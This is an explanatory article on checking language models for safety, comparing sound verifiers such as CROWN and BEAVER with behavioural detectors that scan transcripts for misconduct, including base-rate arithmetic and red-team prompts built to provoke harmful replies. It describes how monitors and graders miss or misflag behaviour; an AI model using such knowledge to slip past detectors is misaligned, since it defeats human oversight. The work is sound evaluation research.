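A behavioural alarm comes with a transcript, so anyone can see what the model did and argue about whether it was harmful. A sound checker's alarm may not correspond to any unsafe behaviour. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, explains the problem for attention, the operation that lets a language model combine information from different words. If nobody knows how loose the checker's bound is, a weak result could mean either a poor bound or a fragile model.

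A clean result is stronger evidence when it comes from a sound checker. The proof covers inputs that nobody would think to try, but it holds only for the property as written and the network as modelled, and only if no bug breaks soundness. A useless network can also have valid proofs. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), two text classifiers trained for certification gave every document the same answer. Every correct classification came with a proof because changing the document could never change the answer.

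A clean behavioural test supports only a statistical claim. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply a standard formula. If n independent replies to one prompt contain nothing harmful, then with confidence 1 − α the chance of a harmful reply is at most

1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

After 1,000 clean replies, the upper limit on the rate of harmful replies is about 0.53% at 99% confidence, so a million replies could still include around 5,300 harmful ones. This limit applies only to the prompt and configuration tested. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, a model produced no harmful replies to a prompt at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0, which makes its choice of words more random.

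More computation helps a checker only if it addresses the cause of the looseness. Ataei bounded the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Giving α-CROWN 20 to 500 steps to optimise its slopes changed its looseness, relative to a tighter method, by less than 0.1%. Splitting the problem into cases helped much more, reducing the typical gap between the tighter method's bound and the highest output found by search from 8.7% to 2.0% of the output's range.

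Accepting a proof still means trusting the tool that produced it, but Kaulen and colleagues describe making competition tools write out their proofs as a long-term goal. People have to judge disputes about a transcript or about whether a written property forbids the right thing.

### Why most flags are false when failures are rare

Suppose a company scans 100,000 transcripts, and 1 in 1,000 shows real misconduct. Its detector catches 95% of the 100 bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones. That makes 95 real flags and 999 false ones, so only 8.7% of the flags are real.

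The company could add a second detector of the same quality and keep only the transcripts that both flag. The benefit depends on how often the second detector repeats the first one's mistakes.

| Detectors | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Bad transcripts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 999 | 8.7% | 5 |
| Two with independent errors | 90 | 10 | 90% | 10 |
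| Two, where the second repeats 30% of the false flags | 90 | 300 | 23% | 10 |
| Two identical copies | 95 | 999 | 8.7% | 5 |

If the two detectors' errors were independent, the second would flag only 1% of the first one's 999 false alarms. It will probably flag more, even if it flags 1% of ordinary harmless transcripts, because each false alarm contains something that set off the first detector, such as a poisoning in a murder mystery, and the same passage will probably set off the second. For half of the remaining flags to be real, the second detector would have to reject about 91% of the false ones.

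A different test doesn't solve this if it uses the same detector to grade outputs. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that ordinary benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs, use the same automatic graders. An unreliable grader therefore undermines both.

The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare real cases are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the consequences for software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. Its example is a small installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged 1 harmless record in 100,000, only 66% of its alarms would be correct. If it caught 70% of intrusions, the figure would fall only to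 58%, because false alarms affect the result much more than missed intrusions do.

Axelsson also notes that when intrusions are rare, nearly every record without an alarm is harmless, however bad the detector is. In the transcript example, 99.9% of unflagged transcripts would be harmless if the detector never flagged anything, compared with 99.995% for the working detector. Because both figures are so high, the share of unflagged transcripts that are harmless is poor evidence that a detector works. Its catch rate on known bad transcripts is much better evidence.

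### Why a second check works differently for a sound checker

Rare violations also make most of a sound checker's alarms false, as the earlier formula for the share of false alarms shows. Suppose a checker examines 100,000 properties, of which 100 are violated, and fails to prove 1% of the 99,900 that hold. It raises 100 real alarms and 999 false ones, so 9.1% of its alarms are real, almost the same share as for the transcript detector.

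Running the checker again produces the same false alarms because they come from fixed calculations, though time limits or random searches can cause some changes. For example, rerunning CROWN on the two-ReLU network from earlier gives the same upper bound of 1 and no new evidence about whether the output can exceed 0.6.

Refinement can settle the question, as splitting did for that network, and then nobody has to investigate the alarm again unless the network or property changes.

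If a tighter verifier proves 90% of the 999 falsely flagged properties, about 100 false alarms remain alongside the 100 real ones, so half of the alarms are now real. The verifier still flags every real violation, because a sound method cannot prove a false property. The two independent transcript detectors, by contrast, missed about ten bad transcripts between them.

A tighter verifier can clear false alarms from a looser one even if their errors aren't independent. If both tend to fail on the same properties, the tighter one will clear fewer alarms, but each proof it finds is still valid. Shared bugs are the exception, because they can make both verifiers accept the same false proof.

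### The price of fewer alarms

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more misconduct. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the company's false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% and its catch rate from 95% to 70%. The detector then flags about 170 transcripts instead of 1,094, and 41% of the flags are correct instead of 8.7%. But it misses 30 bad transcripts instead of 5.

A sound checker can raise fewer false alarms without missing any violations. On the two-ReLU network, the upper bound is 1 with interval arithmetic, 0.75 with α-CROWN and 0.5 with splitting. No sound upper bound can be below the true maximum of 0.5, so if the limit were 0.4, all three methods would correctly raise an alarm.

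Tighter bounds usually take more computing time. On GPT-2 small's attention heads, CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case, while Ataei's tighter method typically took 22 seconds when every word in the context could vary. CROWN's bounds exceeded the highest known output by about 8 to 22 times as much as Ataei's did.

Better mathematics can sometimes make a checker more precise without making it slower. Attention uses a function called softmax to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. If a checker knows a range for each score, the worst case puts every score at one end of its range. With 16 scores there are 65,536 such combinations, but *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that a checker needs to try only 17 of them. On small networks that distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, with pixel changes of up to 0.03, the method raised the share of images proved safe from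 20.3% to 77.8%. It was also faster than standard CROWN in the paper's timing tests on small attention models.

Giving up soundness brings back the detector's tradeoff between false alarms and missed violations. If a developer reduces false alarms by accepting any network whose bound exceeds the limit by no more than 0.15, then with a limit of 0.6, the two-ReLU network would pass with its α-CROWN bound of 0.75. A different network with the same bound would also pass, even if its output reached 0.7 and so violated the limit.

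Some researchers make this trade openly. According to its developer's description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, the sampling tool SobolBox computes an underapproximation, a range that can leave out some of the network's outputs. This avoids false alarms from overapproximation, but the tool can report a false property as proved. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) describes certificates that guarantee a language model's performance on all but a permitted fraction of altered prompts, called the "failure ratio". One test uses a ratio of 0.1, which would allow one altered version in ten to fail.

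### How far sound checking reaches into language models

Wadhwa and colleagues' tool, BEAVER, takes one fixed prompt and computes sound bounds on the probability that a language model's reply satisfies a property. Most verification covers a range of inputs. By asking this narrower question, they were able to compute bounds for five models, the largest being Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters.

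A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word, so its possible replies form a branching tree. BEAVER repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished reply and applies an automatic grader to each complete one. Suppose it has found acceptable replies with a total probability of 60% and violations with a total of 15%, leaving 25% unexplored. The chance of an acceptable reply is then between 60% and 85%. The unexplored part has the same effect as the surplus in an overapproximation, but the search can keep reducing it.

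BEAVER calls a prompt "risky" if the chance of an acceptable reply is provably below 90% and "safe" if it is provably at least 90%. Otherwise the prompt is "open". A "safe" prompt could still produce a violation up to 10% of the time.

The tests checked three properties, which were that the reply must not contain an email address from a leaked collection, insecure C or C++ code, or toxic language. For each property, Wadhwa and colleagues combined benchmark requests with instructions designed to provoke bad replies, making 300 prompts. On toxicity, Llama 3.3 was risky on 279 prompts and safe on one, and 20 were unresolved. On insecure code, it was risky on 155 and safe on 25, and 120 were unresolved. Each prompt took about two minutes on average across the models.

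The same results also show, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in the email test's distribution were risky for every model. The result for each prompt is exact, and the uncertainty comes from sampling the prompts.

BEAVER's bounds cover replies of only up to 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other properties, at a temperature of 1. Computing them requires access to the model's probabilities, which outsiders usually lack for closed models. The bounds also depend on the grader. If the toxicity classifier misclassifies a quotation in a history lesson as abuse, BEAVER will count that reply as a violation, and exploring more of the tree won't correct the error. A sound calculation can therefore still produce a false alarm, for the same reason a behavioural evaluation can.

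Nazeri and colleagues also search the tree of replies, but they steer the search towards harmful ones and add up the probabilities of those they find. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, but it may fall below it because the search can miss harmful replies. The method can therefore prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe.

Proving something about a whole range of inputs to a language model is much harder. Ataei shows that bounding a single attention head can be NP-hard with only two tokens, because attention multiplies quantities that can all change at once. Checkers that bound each operation separately also add up worst cases that can't occur together. For example, one step in GPT-2 small measures how much 768 numbers vary. A limited change to the input can't push every number to its own worst case, but bounding each number separately includes that impossible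 case. In a simple case, this overstates the nonlinear part of the change by a factor of 767.

Ataei's method avoids much of this error within one attention head. When each token's internal representation could change by up to 0.2% of its size, the gap between each bound and the highest output found was at most 10% of the output's range. But the method covers one head at a time, and Ataei leaves bounds through several layers to future work. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies one behaviour, closing quotation marks, at the scale of GPT-2. Its proof concerns a specially built component rather than the mechanism the original model learned.

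Longer inputs make the problem harder too. In a test by Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi on artificial attention problems, the share proved safe fell from 18% with 4 tokens to 0.7% with 16 and to zero with 32 or more. Part of this decline may reflect a real loss of safety, because attacks also came closer to succeeding as the number of tokens grew.

The networks in the verification competition show how large the remaining gap is. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 benchmarks include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the vision transformers, which use attention as language models do, have at most 76,000. The safeNLP networks have about 4,000, and the benchmark does not include the language model that supplies their inputs.
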